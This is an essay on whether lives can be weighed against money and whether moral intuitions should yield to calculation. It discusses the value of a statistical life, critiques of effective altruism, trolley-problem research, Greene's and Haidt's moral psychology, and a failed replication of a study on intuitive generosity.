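The US Department of Transportation's guidance puts the value of a statistical life at $13.7 million in 2024 dollars. By this standard, a highway barrier that should prevent one death over its lifetime is worth building if it costs $5 million, but not if it costs $20 million, unless it has other benefits, such as preventing injuries. The department bases its figure on studies of wages. If workers in a dangerous job earn $1,370 a year more than similar workers in a safe one, and their yearly risk of death is higher by 1 in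 10,000, they accept the extra risk at a rate of $13.7 million per expected death.

Officials who use such figures can still insult people. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency faced protests over an analysis that valued the lives of people over seventy at 37 percent less than those of younger adults, and it dropped the discount. The discount described what older people would pay for a little more safety, not what their lives were worth. The protesters still had a point, because if an agency uses a lower figure for one group, that group gets less protection, whatever the figure was meant to measure.

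### Should lives and money share a scale?

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to the method itself. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways, not just to different degrees. They love their children, respect their colleagues, admire a painting and use a frying pan. In her view, prices suit things that people properly use and exchange, and pricing a person or a friendship values it in the wrong way, however high the price.

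Anderson also doubts that wages reveal how much people value their lives. A man may work on a dangerous site because he has children to feed and no better offer. His extra pay shows what his employer had to pay him in those circumstances. It doesn't show that he weighed his life against the money and thought the exchange fair, let alone that the government should apply the same rate to people who never agreed to a risk. She would rather have citizens argue about such policies together than have experts infer the answer from people's choices as workers and shoppers.

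Psychologists have found that the attitude she defends is common. Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people who are asked what their children or friendships are worth in money find the question offensive as well as difficult. Difficulty alone can't explain the offense, since people compare apples with oranges at the supermarket without shame, as Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, they write that "to compare is to destroy." Part of being a friend is refusing to treat the friendship as something with a cash equivalent, so a person who names a sum is already not quite a friend.

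This seems right about friends and children, but less clearly so about a stranger's safety. A transport official isn't friends with the drivers on a mountain road, so she betrays no friendship by looking up the price of a barrier. She owes them a fair share of protection, which she can't work out without knowing what protection costs.

### Budgets that trade lives anyway

The main reply to Anderson is that public budgets already trade lives against money, whether or not anyone writes down the rate. Suppose a road agency has $20 million. It can rebuild one junction, which would prevent one death, or put barriers on ten bends, which would prevent ten. If it rebuilds the junction because residents campaigned for it, nine more people will die than if it had installed the barriers. The agency will have spent $20 million to prevent one death and declined to prevent ten others at $2 million each,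 and because it never stated those figures, the people who drive round the bends had no chance to object to them.

People who refuse to count therefore still trade lives against money, but the trade is harder to see. This is a particular problem for Anderson, because citizens can hardly argue about a choice they haven't been shown. Official figures also allow uncomfortable comparisons. At $5,500 per life saved, the $13.7 million that American officials would spend to prevent one death on the roads could save about 2,500 people from malaria. This doesn't mean that one American is worth 2,500 Congolese, but it does show how unequally the world's money protects people.

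The reply has limits, because the road agency could have chosen correctly without any value of a statistical life. It only had to compare one death with ten. It needs a dollar figure to decide how much to spend on barriers and how much to leave for schools. Anderson could let citizens settle that by debate. Their decision would still imply some sum per life, but she could treat the sum as a record of their decision and deny that it measures what a life is worth. That is a reasonable way to understand the official figure too, and it leaves people free to change the figure if they come to think that safety deserves more.

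People who say that some things must never be traded may also hold this view less firmly than they think. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) studied such views, including the belief that no economic gain could justify clear-cutting an old forest. When asked to think of counterexamples, some people became less absolute, presumably because they had not considered the question before. Someone who says that no sum is too great to save a life may be thinking only of the money and not of other patients it could treat.

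### Losing sight of the person

A person can accept all this and still feel that something human is missing. In *Getting Good*, Levov (2026) describes hearing Singer's drowning child argument at a college near the farm where he worked. He wondered who this fictitious child was, and why he should send money to somebody he knew nothing about. Back at the farm, he and his friends tried to refute the argument from every angle. One of them picked a ripe tomato, held it up as evidence, and declared that the world is a mysterious place. Levov tried hard to forget the child in the pond, but the argument still bothered him.

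The philosopher Alice Crary develops this complaint much more fully in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* (2021). She accuses effective altruists of looking at morality with a "god's eye," as if they stood nowhere in particular and had no attachments. From that standpoint, they compare options with measures such as the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in perfect health as 1 and a year in worse health as less. Some have used QALYs to decide whether it would do more good to spare ten people from AIDS or a hundred from severe arthritis.

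Using this measure can mean overlooking the person. Suppose a treatment would give either of two patients 20 more years. One would be in full health, which makes 20 QALYs. The other has a disability rated at 0.7 on the scale, which makes 14. A hospital that simply maximized QALYs would save the first patient, although the second may want to live just as much and have as much to live for. This is a serious fault in the measure, but a hospital can correct it while still counting lives, by giving equal weight to each patient's survival.

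Crary's deeper objection applies whatever measure is used. Many critics of effective altruism draw on Bernard Williams. The philosopher Jeff McMahan's *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* quotes several, including Nakul Krishna, who complains that utilitarians rule out from the start that it could matter to him which person he is. Effective altruists tend to hear this as a plea to protect one's own moral purity while others suffer, and they dismiss it as self-indulgent. Crary thinks they have missed a better argument. She follows philosophers who were at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. On her reading, they allowed that some of what matters in a situation is real but visible only to people with the right sensitivities. For example, a nurse who has looked after her own dying father may notice that a patient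 feels humiliated when a survey records only that he is clean and fed. If much of what matters is like this, we don't see more clearly by setting aside our feelings and attachments.

Crary also thinks the method misdirects money, because charities that do something simple and quick are the easiest to measure. Her main example is Animal Charity Evaluators. Six of the eight farm-animal charities it rated most highly in 2019 worked mainly on improving conditions within industrial farming. She contrasts them with vegan groups in Black and Brown neighborhoods in the United States that work through churches and local markets, and whose results are hard to quantify. In her remarks for *Debate about Effective Altruism* (2024), she said that human lives are more complicated than effective altruists tell us. She added that aid experts knew before the movement existed that a program can do well in a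 randomized trial and fail in real life.

Some effective altruists accept part of this and answer that they should learn to measure the effects of political movements as well. Crary thinks that answer is confused, because efforts to change what a society considers acceptable don't have predictable results, and because it is sometimes right to give people what they are owed even if something else would make them happier. The point about what people are owed is a good one, since a charity that counts only well-being can't account for what is owed to people whose fields were stolen or whose treaties were broken.

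But Crary relies on consequences more than she admits. She worries that better conditions on factory farms may help the industry survive, in which case more animals will suffer. This is a prediction about numbers, and it may be correct. She also ends her discussion of farming by recommending work that has some chance of being "more than accidentally effective." Here she and the people she criticizes both seem to want a better estimate of what will happen.

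She also doesn't show that counting itself makes individuals disappear. Nobody can picture the 67,000 people whose deaths a large grant for nets may prevent, and refusing to count them doesn't help a donor see them any better. When a second person is in danger on one side of a choice, as in the earlier discussion of Taurek, counting is what allows that person to make a difference to the outcome. The child Levov knew nothing about had parents and a name, which Levov didn't learn because he was too far away, not because anyone had used arithmetic.

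### The administrator and the child

In another experiment, Tetlock's group studied how people judge someone who must choose between saving a child and saving money. According to *Automatic Norms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, 228 people each read one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who runs health care management at a major hospital. Johnny, a five-year-old, needs a liver transplant. In half the versions, Robert could save Johnny or another child. In the other half, he could save Johnny or keep a million dollars for the hospital's other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. The versions also differed in whether Robert decided quickly or agonized, and in what he chose.

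Tetlock and colleagues call the first choice a tragic trade-off, since it sets one sacred value against another, and the second a taboo trade-off, since it sets a sacred value against money. They predicted that people would resent Robert for even thinking about the taboo trade-off, and would resent him more the longer he thought, and the results fitted. Readers were most outraged when he deliberated at length and then kept the money. Long deliberation made them think worse of him even if he saved Johnny in the end, but better of him when the alternative was saving another child.

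This is the clearest evidence that people object to calculation itself and not only to its results. But the outrage is poor evidence that Robert is callous. Equipment keeps patients alive, and good doctors save people whom worse ones would lose, so other patients' lives were at stake in the second story too, although it didn't mention them. If the story had said that the million dollars would pay for machines to keep six other children alive, the choice would have been tragic, and an evening would have seemed the least time Robert should spend on it. It would be different if a father hesitated to spend a million dollars on his own son, because Robert is responsible for everyone in the hospital.

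People also disagree about what is taboo. Tetlock's group expected free-market libertarians to accept a trade in body organs that most Democrats and Republicans would reject, and Marxists to object even to some ordinary market transactions. Liberals might complain that charging for medical care already puts a price on life, while conservatives saw nothing wrong with it. If people draw the line in such different places, we can't rely on their disgust alone to decide where it should be.

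### Do people who calculate deserve distrust?

In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* (2016), the psychologists Everett, Pizarro and Crockett tested whether people trust those who calculate. They used dilemmas in which someone can save several people by killing one. Across five studies, participants judged people who refused to kill more moral and trustworthy than people who accepted killing, and preferred them as partners.

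They also trusted them with more money. The usual test is a trust game. *The costs of being consequentialist* describes a later version, in which one player receives up to 30 cents and can send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter doubles the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Sending money makes sense only if you expect the other player to be fair.

FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments* lists one replication of the finding, from 2017, and records it as successful. But Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, noted that earlier researchers had used only a few dilemmas, and found that the preference depends on the details of the case.

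Pizarro told Newswise that people look for partners who will treat them with "unwavering loyalty and respect," even if the mathematics doesn't work out. If I know that you would push a man off a bridge to save five others, I may wonder what you would do to me. But a donor who compares charities isn't proposing to harm anyone. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) separated two things that utilitarians endorse, harming one person to save more and treating everyone's well-being as equally important. In four studies, the 2,086 participants had a strong preference against people who accepted harm. Their preference against impartial people was weaker and depended on the relationship. They didn't want an impartial friend or spouse, but they had no such objection to an impartial political leader.

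A wife can sensibly and consistently hope that her husband won't have "one thought too many" before saving her, and want the head of the health service to deliberate carefully.

Distrust is evidence about character only if the people who attract it really behave worse. In Edge's *Inferring Trustworthiness From Moral Decision Making*, Daniel Kahneman asked Molly Crockett whether people are wired to like those who follow rules or those who are trustworthy, since these don't seem to be the same. Crockett replied that we can't see inside other people's heads, so we infer their trustworthiness from the judgments they make.

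Such inferences can be wrong. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, had people play a trust game for real money after answering a dilemma about killing one person to save others. According to a later correction, players sent an average of 69.2 percent of their money to those who had refused to kill and 57.7 percent to those who had not. But the two groups were equally trustworthy when they decided how much to give back. An earlier study with imaginary money found the same for trust, although those who refused to kill cooperated more in a group game. On this evidence, we can learn rather little from people's answers to such dilemmas about how they will treat a partner.

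*Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016), by Jillian Jordan and her colleagues, examined a different kind of calculation, in which people weigh the cost to themselves before helping someone. In one experiment, participants could choose whether to find out the exact cost before deciding. In another, the researchers timed their decisions. Observers put more trust in people who helped without checking the cost, or without hesitating, and these helpers did return more money in a later trust game. People also calculated less when they knew others could see how they decided. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, a 2024 paper with five experiments, replicated the finding that uncalculated help makes people look trustworthy.

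So the suspicion is partly justified. Someone who checks how much they would lose before helping may well refuse when they would lose more. Jordan's helpers were making this kind of calculation. A donor who asks how many children a net protects is calculating how much other people would gain, and may already have decided how much to give. Observers could easily confuse the two kinds of people, since both calculate, but the experiments give no reason to think that such a donor is selfish.

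They may also explain why the suspicion persists when it does no good. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which people contribute to a common project and others then decide whom to trust. Whether people contribute depends on how much they give up by doing so, because a large sacrifice shows that they can probably be trusted later. The results don't depend on the benefit to the group, and they hold even if the contribution helps nobody, as with some displays of loyalty. If real communities work like this, a person can earn a reputation for goodness by making large sacrifices for a useless cause. Observers looking for a loyal partner would have reason to be impressed, even though the sacrifices do nothing for someone who needs a malaria net.

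### "Shrimp over families"

In autumn 2026, these complaints became part of American politics. In mid-September, the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind the movement "pretty dystopian." The quarrel was mainly about artificial intelligence, as Scribner (2026) explains in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Many effective altruists support work on the dangers of AI, and the administration didn't want to slow its development. But the older objection to calculation soon came up too. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Nolan and Forlini (2026) described the founders as wanting to treat charity and ethics "like a math problem," and noted that the movement is easy to caricature as elitist and out of touch. In December, Atwell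 (2026), a conservative columnist, made the charge in his title, *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism*.

Critics on the left also attacked effective altruism, though they had no wish to help the administration. Futrelle (2026), in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, called it a "techbro creed" with far worse excesses than gloom about AI. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that the Silicon Valley elite adopted it because it justified hoarding wealth. Crary had made a similar criticism in 2021. She called the movement a case of "moral corruption" because it encourages people to get rich within the economic system that, in her view, causes much of the suffering they then pay to relieve.

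In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) replied on October 20 to an internal White House memo that accused effective altruists of "putting shrimp over families." He wrote that donors advised by GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives, or about one for every $4,100. Meanwhile, he wrote, the administration had cut foreign aid in a way that has probably caused hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. He also repeated his old argument that people in rich countries walk past drowning children all the time.

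This is an effective answer to the memo, because the people whom the nets protect have families. Singer's remarks about President Trump's poor approval ratings are beside the point, since an unpopular government can still be right about a philosophical movement. He also says little to the critics on the left, who could accept all his figures and still ask why a few rich people should decide where so much money goes. That question is becoming more pressing. Puel (2026), in *Qu’est-ce que l’altruisme efficace ?*, cites an estimate that Anthropic, an AI company with close ties to the movement, could direct up to $156 billion to philanthropy. Yet this objection is to who holds the money rather than to counting, and a public body that took over the decision would need the same figures.

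The question about shrimp deserves a better answer than Singer gave. Some effective altruists pay to make shrimp farming less painful because so many animals are involved. A Kantian would say that shrimp have no dignity, so no number of them could matter more than a family. That argument would have disgusted Schopenhauer, who found it revolting that Kant condemned cruelty to animals only because it might dull people's sympathy for one another.

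Someone who wants to compare shrimp with people has to guess how much a shrimp's suffering counts. If it counts a thousandth as much as a person's, relieving 100,000 shrimp does as much good as relieving 100 people. If it counts a millionth as much, relieving them does a tenth as much good as relieving one person. Nobody knows which guess is closer to the truth, or whether shrimp suffer at all, so the answer depends almost entirely on the guess. A donor can reasonably refuse to rely on it without thinking that the comparison insults anyone.

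## Should moral intuition yield when it conflicts with calculation?

A calculation is easy to set aside when it rests on a guess, such as how much shrimp suffer. Choosing between intuition and calculation is harder when nobody disputes the numbers but many people still feel that acting on them would be wrong. Philosophers and psychologists have studied this conflict mainly through thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people.

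### Three ways to save five people

In the switch case, you can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you are on a bridge over the track, next to a very large stranger. You are too light to stop the trolley yourself, so the only way to save the five is to push him in front of it. He will die, but his body will stop the trolley.

In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put both cases, and a third called the loop, to 70,000 people. These are the average shares who would sacrifice one person in each case.

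| Case | How you save the five | Would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person | 81% |
| Loop | Divert it onto a side track that leads back to the five, where one person's body stops it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge | 51% |

The order was the same in every country. *Beyond Trolleyology* reports that a separate study in 45 countries also found that people everywhere preferred diverting the trolley to pushing the man. The percentages are less reliable, because the participants were visitors to a popular website and about a third were young, college-educated men. Earlier researchers usually found that most people refuse to push.

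People were also less willing to sacrifice anyone in countries where it is hard to make new friends. Awad's group suggests that people there can't risk an opinion that makes them look untrustworthy. The group thinks the shared order reflects basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 study, objects that the group had no evidence for this.

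The loop case is a problem for the most natural justification for diverting the trolley but not pushing the man. A follower of Kant might say that pushing the man uses him merely as a means, whereas someone who diverts the trolley would be delighted to find the side track empty. But in the loop case you need the person's body to stop the trolley, just as you do on the bridge, and most people would still divert it. Singer (2005) observes in *Ethics and Intuitions* that philosophers have kept proposing other principles, only for their colleagues to find cases that don't fit.

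### A camera with two modes

The psychologist Joshua Greene wanted to know why people respond as they do, not whether their responses are right. He thinks the idea of pushing someone to his death triggers an automatic emotional response against it. The idea of throwing a switch triggers a weaker response or none, so people reason that one death is better than five. In the footbridge case, the emotional response usually overrides the same reasoning.

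Greene (2013), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings for portraits and landscapes and a manual mode. "Automatic settings are efficient, but inflexible," he writes. In a talk published by Edge, he added that the automatic settings work well most of the time, while manual mode requires photographers to know what they are doing but lets them take on new kinds of problems.

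Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best outcome. Greene thinks that typically deontological judgments come from emotion, and typically consequentialist ones from deliberate reasoning. This reverses a common view. As Berker (2009) notes in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, people usually associate deontology with reason and consequentialism with feeling.

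Greene and his colleagues (2001) tested this in *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*. In each of two experiments, nine people answered 60 questions while in a brain scanner. Some questions had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. Data from such scans are too noisy to compare just two cases, so the researchers sorted the moral questions into "personal" and "impersonal" ones. A personal dilemma had to involve serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and the harm could not come from deflecting an existing threat. Pushing the man off the bridge and throwing people off a sinking lifeboat counted as personal, while diverting the trolley and keeping the money from a lost wallet counted as impersonal.

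When people considered personal dilemmas, brain areas that other researchers had linked to emotion became more active, and areas linked to working memory became less active. People who approved of a personal harm took 6.8 seconds on average to respond, while people who disapproved took 5.0 seconds, which seemed to suggest that those who approved first had to overcome a feeling.

The difference in response times was an artifact. The personal dilemmas included one about an architect who could push his hateful boss off a building and pass it off as an accident. Almost everyone quickly said no to cases like this, which lowered the average time for disapproval. When McGuire and colleagues looked only at dilemmas in which the harm would do a greater good, the difference disappeared. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) called their analysis an "excellent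 piece of scientific detective-work" and accepted that his response times did not support the theory.

He pointed to other evidence. In a 2008 experiment, people judged difficult dilemmas while doing another demanding mental task. The task slowed those who approved of killing one person to save several, but not those who disapproved. In another study, patients with damage to a brain area involved in emotion approved about five times as often as healthy people. People who had just watched a funny clip from *Saturday Night Live* were more willing to push the man than those who had watched a dull documentary.

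Each of these results has a weakness. Berker notes that Greene's theory predicts the extra task would make people both slower and less likely to approve, but it only made them slower. The patients also had damage to an area associated with reasoning. Greene's follow-up to the first scans, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, raises another problem. In difficult personal dilemmas, an area linked to abstract reasoning was more active when people approved of the harm, as the theory predicts, but so was an area linked to emotion. Berker still thinks some modified version of the theory may well be true, which seems a fair reading of the evidence.

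### Reasons that come afterwards

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt claims more generally that people reach most moral judgments by intuition and use reasoning mainly to defend them afterwards. In his best-known example, a brother and sister, Mark and Julie, decide to have sex while on vacation. They use two forms of contraception. They enjoy the sex but decide not to do it again. They keep it secret, and it brings them closer.

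Most people quickly say that this was wrong. They mention inbreeding, then remember the contraception. They suggest the two might have been hurt, though the story makes clear that they weren't. Eventually, many say they can't explain why it's wrong but just know it is. Since they keep the judgment after giving up every reason for it, the reasons probably didn't produce it.

However, people can have reasons they can't state. Most English speakers know that "a big red ball" sounds right and "a red big ball" doesn't, but few could give the rule. Joshua May, in *Empirical Work in Moral Psychology* (2012, revised 2016), describes critics of Haidt who think moral intuitions similarly come from complicated reasoning that people aren't aware of. Other critics point out that people can use conscious reasoning to correct automatic responses, including racial bias.

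Haidt's early work also emphasized disgust. In one experiment, some of the participants who sat at a filthy desk judged certain acts more harshly than those at a clean one. But in 2015, Landy and Goodwin combined more than 50 experiments on disgust and found a small effect in the published studies and none in the unpublished ones. Haidt now talks less about emotion and more about automatic intuition, which may or may not involve feeling.

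### The argument against trusting intuition

Critics of utilitarianism often argue from intuitions. In one example, a sheriff can frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching six others. The critics say that utilitarians would have to approve, that framing him is obviously wrong, and that utilitarianism is therefore false.

Singer replies that if such intuitions are "the biological residue of our evolutionary history," it is unclear why they should count against a theory. For most of that history, people lived in small groups and could kill one another only at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling. It would not be surprising if they evolved a strong reaction against this kind of violence, and no comparable reaction to throwing a switch. Singer thinks knowing where an intuition comes from can give us a reason to distrust it, though he doesn't claim that evolution shows what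 is right.

He and Greene argue roughly as follows.

1. The feeling that stops people from pushing the man is a response to how close and physical the killing would be.
2. It makes no moral difference how close and physical a killing is.
3. So the feeling is a response to something that makes no moral difference.
4. The judgment that it is better to lose one life than five doesn't have this fault.
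5. So when the two conflict, the judgment about numbers deserves more trust.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from a variation on the footbridge case. According to May, people are more willing to drop the man onto the track by flipping a switch that opens a trapdoor than to push him, even though in both cases he dies and his body stops the trolley.

If the argument works, it also applies to helping others. Our ancestors could rescue a child about to fall into a well but could do nothing for a child on another continent. That might be partly why people feel so much more strongly about the nearby child. Someone who thinks distance makes no moral difference could then dismiss the feeling that distant children matter less.

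### What a brain scan can show

Berker argues that Greene's brain scans contribute nothing to this argument. They might if we knew that emotions mislead people about morality, but many philosophers believe that emotions help people notice what matters. We also cannot assume that moral feelings are unreliable shortcuts. Psychologists can identify bad shortcuts in reasoning about probability because they know the correct answers, but people disagree about the correct answers in ethics.

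The argument therefore depends on the second premise, that closeness makes no moral difference. Singer and Greene both acknowledge that this is a moral judgment, and brain scans could not confirm it. Anyone who accepts the premise doesn't need the scans, because the argument would be just as good if the reluctance to push involved no emotion, or if a single system in the brain produced both judgments. Berker allows that neuroscience can give philosophers hints, and compares it to a friend who suggests a theorem that might help you prove something, since a proof that works doesn't depend on your friend's word.

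Berker also doubts the first premise. In a case devised by Frances Kamm, the trolley is heading for five people on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but its movement will crush a bystander. This is about as physical as pushing a man off a bridge, yet Kamm thinks it is permissible. If most people agree with her, their reluctance on the footbridge must be a response to something more complicated than closeness, which may seem less irrelevant once we know what it is.

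The fourth premise is also open to dispute. Deontologists can say that people who judge by calculation overlook something important, such as the fact that the man on the bridge is a separate person who gets nothing in return when the five survive. Singer and Greene would disagree, but that returns them to the old dispute between consequentialists and deontologists.

Berker is right about the brain scans, but other experiments can do more than he suggests. People can't easily tell by introspection whether their reluctance depends on having to push the man. Researchers can find out by changing how he falls and asking again. If someone would open a trapdoor under him but wouldn't push him, and agrees that the method makes no difference, they have to revise one of those answers.

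Someone who notices the inconsistency could keep the refusal to push and decide that opening the trapdoor is wrong too. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make these cases famous, came to a similar conclusion about the switch in 2008, when she argued that a bystander may not divert the trolley.

Irrelevant details also affect people's judgments in cases other than the footbridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006) reports that the order in which people read such cases changes how they judge them, even among professional philosophers, who already know the examples. This is a reason to be less confident about intuitions of every kind, not just deontological ones.

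### Feelings that learn

A person's feelings can change with experience, unlike the preset automatic settings on Greene's camera. In a 2014 article, *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, Peter Railton argued that the emotional system is good at learning. It tracks risks and benefits and adjusts to new information, often without the person noticing. An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient whose chart looks normal, and turn out to be right, long before she can say what bothered her. On this view, a moral intuition can be an accurate response to evidence that a person has absorbed but can't put into words.

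Railton answered Haidt's story of Mark and Julie, a brother and sister who sleep together, with one about siblings who play Russian roulette for fun and come to no harm. Most people could say what was wrong with that. Perhaps Mark and Julie also took a foolish risk with their relationship and were lucky. People who mention the possible harm may have the right reason and give it up too easily when told that nothing bad happened.

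The reluctance to push a man off a bridge may also reflect what people have learned about the world. In real life, nobody could be certain that his body would stop a trolley. Berker points to one of Greene's later studies, in which participants who didn't accept that killing one person was certain to save the five were more likely to disapprove of the killing. They had apparently replaced the philosopher's case with a more realistic one, in which their disapproval is hard to fault.

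But feelings can become accurate only if people find out when their feelings are wrong. A father who tries to comfort his daughter knows within minutes whether it has helped. A donor who ignores an appeal for mosquito nets never learns which child died, so nothing corrects the donor's feelings. This partly supports another of Greene's arguments, that people should trust conscious reasoning more than automatic responses when a problem is unfamiliar, since distant strangers and very large numbers are unfamiliar to almost everybody. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticizes Greene's argument.

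Experience also teaches people what happens without teaching them whether it is right. Huckleberry Finn's concern for Jim and his guilt about helping a runaway both fitted the surroundings in which he acquired them. Railton's account explains how an intuition can be well informed, but Huck would still have needed another way to tell which feeling to trust.

### Who would push the man?

The philosopher Guy Kahane and his colleagues have found several problems with the idea, suggested by Greene's theory, that people who would push the man are reasoning impartially about everyone's good. In 2008 he and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify Greene's dilemmas. A majority thought that only 5 of the 19 personal dilemmas used in both original experiments offered a choice between a deontological option and a consequentialist one.

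May summarizes two later studies. In the first, from 2012, Kahane's group found that brain areas associated with deliberate thinking were more active when people made counterintuitive judgments, whether or not the judgments were utilitarian. For example, someone who decides on principle that it would be wrong to tell a friend a kind lie is going against her intuitions, but her judgment is Kantian. If so, the activity in Greene's scans may have come from resisting an intuition rather than from utilitarian reasoning in particular.

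The second paper, from 2015, matters more for questions about helping. It found that people who were willing to sacrifice one person for several did not show more impartial concern for the greater good in their other judgments, their character traits or their behavior. People may approve of pushing the man because they care equally about all six people, or because killing someone doesn't bother them much. The patients with brain damage approved more often than other people, but few would choose them as models of impartial concern. Berker notes that many people with such damage make disastrous decisions in their own lives. The lack of a link between accepting such sacrifices and impartial concern may partly explain why others distrust people who accept them.

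Some people may reach the calculating answer without reasoning their way to it. When Greene reexamined his 2008 data, he divided participants by how often they approved of sacrificing one person to save more. When they had no extra task to distract them, those who approved often were faster to approve than to disapprove, while the others were faster to disapprove. The frequent approvers may have thought about such cases so often that the answer has become a habit, or they may never have felt much resistance. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, but either way, a quick answer isn't always the deontological one.

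### Intuitions on both sides

People who calculate assume that five deaths are worse than one and that everyone counts equally, and neither assumption is a result of arithmetic. John Taurek rejected the first, and an egoist doesn't have to accept the second. Henry Sidgwick's self-evident principles are intuitions too, though more abstract ones than the feeling that you shouldn't push a man off a bridge.

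Singer anticipated this objection and replied that if the preference for one death over five is an intuition, it doesn't seem to be a product of our evolutionary past. Berker finds this hard to believe. Our ability to do mathematics also comes from evolution, and nobody distrusts arithmetic for that reason. Other philosophers have used evolution to attack moral judgments in general. Richard Joyce concludes that none of them are justified. Sharon Street thinks that no judgments about value would be justified if values existed independently of us. If either is right, the intuition that everyone counts equally is as open to doubt as any other.

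A defender of Singer can answer that evolution explains some intuitions better than others. We can easily see why natural selection would favor parents who cared most about their own children, but it's much harder to see why it would favor people who cared just as much about everyone else's, so impartiality looks less like a leftover instinct. This is a reasonable point, but it removes only one reason to distrust impartiality. An intuition that evolution can't explain might still come from upbringing, or simply be wrong.

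Singer's attack on intuitions also creates a difficulty for his own case for giving, which starts from the child drowning in a pond. The urge to save that child is immediate and concerns someone close by, so it is the sort of response he thinks evolution would produce. If that origin discredits the reluctance to push the man, it should also discredit the urge to save the child. Singer could say that the pond only illustrates a principle that is plausible on its own, but then he would have to persuade people of it without the example that usually convinces them.

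He would do better to accept that intuitions count for something until we find a reason to doubt them. This is close to John Rawls's method, which *Ethics and Intuitions* criticizes. In that method, people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. Prejudices can survive this process if people are attached to them. To guard against this, people can try to find out what a feeling is a response to, and then ask whether they would defend that as a reason.

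Suppose a woman wants to give to a sick child because she has seen his photograph, although the same money would save several children she hasn't seen. She may find no reason for her preference except the photograph, and few people would say that a child deserves more help because someone photographed him. In that case her feeling should yield. Now suppose she could save five children by secretly taking the medicine that a sixth needs to survive. She feels that this would be wrong, and when she considers why, she thinks that the medicine is his and the others have no right to it. Many people would defend that reason after careful thought, so her feeling doesn't have to yield just because taking the medicine would save more children.

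A donor choosing between charities is usually in the same position as the woman with the photograph, because buying mosquito nets takes nothing that belongs to anyone else.

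## Do people help on impulse, and does argument make them help more?

Asking donors to examine their feelings could do harm if people's first impulse is generous and thinking makes them selfish. David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak seemed to have found this in *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012).

### Ten seconds to decide

In one of their experiments, students in a laboratory played a game in anonymous groups of four. Each student had $4 and chose how much of it to put into a common pool. The researchers doubled the pool and divided it equally among the four. If everyone put in everything, each would leave with $8. But students got back only 50 cents of every dollar they put in, so each would always earn more by contributing nothing. If three students put in everything and the fourth put in nothing, the fourth would leave with $10 and the others with $6.

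Some students had to decide how much to contribute within ten seconds, while others had to wait at least ten seconds. Among students who kept to these limits, those who had to decide quickly contributed about 60 cents more, or 15 percent of their money. In other experiments, people who happened to decide quickly also gave more.

Rand explains this with his social heuristics hypothesis. In daily life, cooperating usually benefits people because they meet again and remember who helped them, so most people get into the habit. When they have time to think, they realize that nobody in this game can reward them later, and they keep more for themselves.

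### The people who missed the deadline

Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment with Rand's advice and original materials, testing 3,596 participants in 21 laboratories in 12 countries. The effect disappeared, and people who had to hurry contributed 0.37 percentage points less than people who had to wait, or about a cent and a half.

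However, two-thirds of the people told to answer within ten seconds took longer, while only 7.5 percent of those told to wait answered too soon. The result depends on whether these people are counted. When Bouwmeester's group left out everyone who broke the time limits, as Rand's group had originally done, people told to hurry gave 10 percentage points more than those told to wait.

Leaving out people who missed the ten-second deadline can make the hurried group look more generous even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose that half of all people decide fast and give $3, the other half decide slowly and give $2, and the instructions to hurry or wait don't change what anyone gives. Both groups then average $2.50. If you drop everyone who missed the deadline, only the fast people remain in the hurried group, and its average rises to $3. The waiting group still contains both kinds of people, so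 its average stays at $2.50.

Counting everyone also has a drawback, because if all the participants had ignored the deadline, researchers would have found no difference even if hurrying makes people generous. But most participants did speed up. In every laboratory except one in India, people with a deadline took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, while people who had to wait took at least 22. To defend the original finding, one would have to assume that the deadline made the latecomers stingier by just enough to cancel out the generosity of the others, which nobody has shown. The original experiment also lacks clear evidence of an effect when all of Rand's students are counted. Those in a hurry gave 49 percent of their money and the others 41 percent, a gap that could be due to chance in such a small study.

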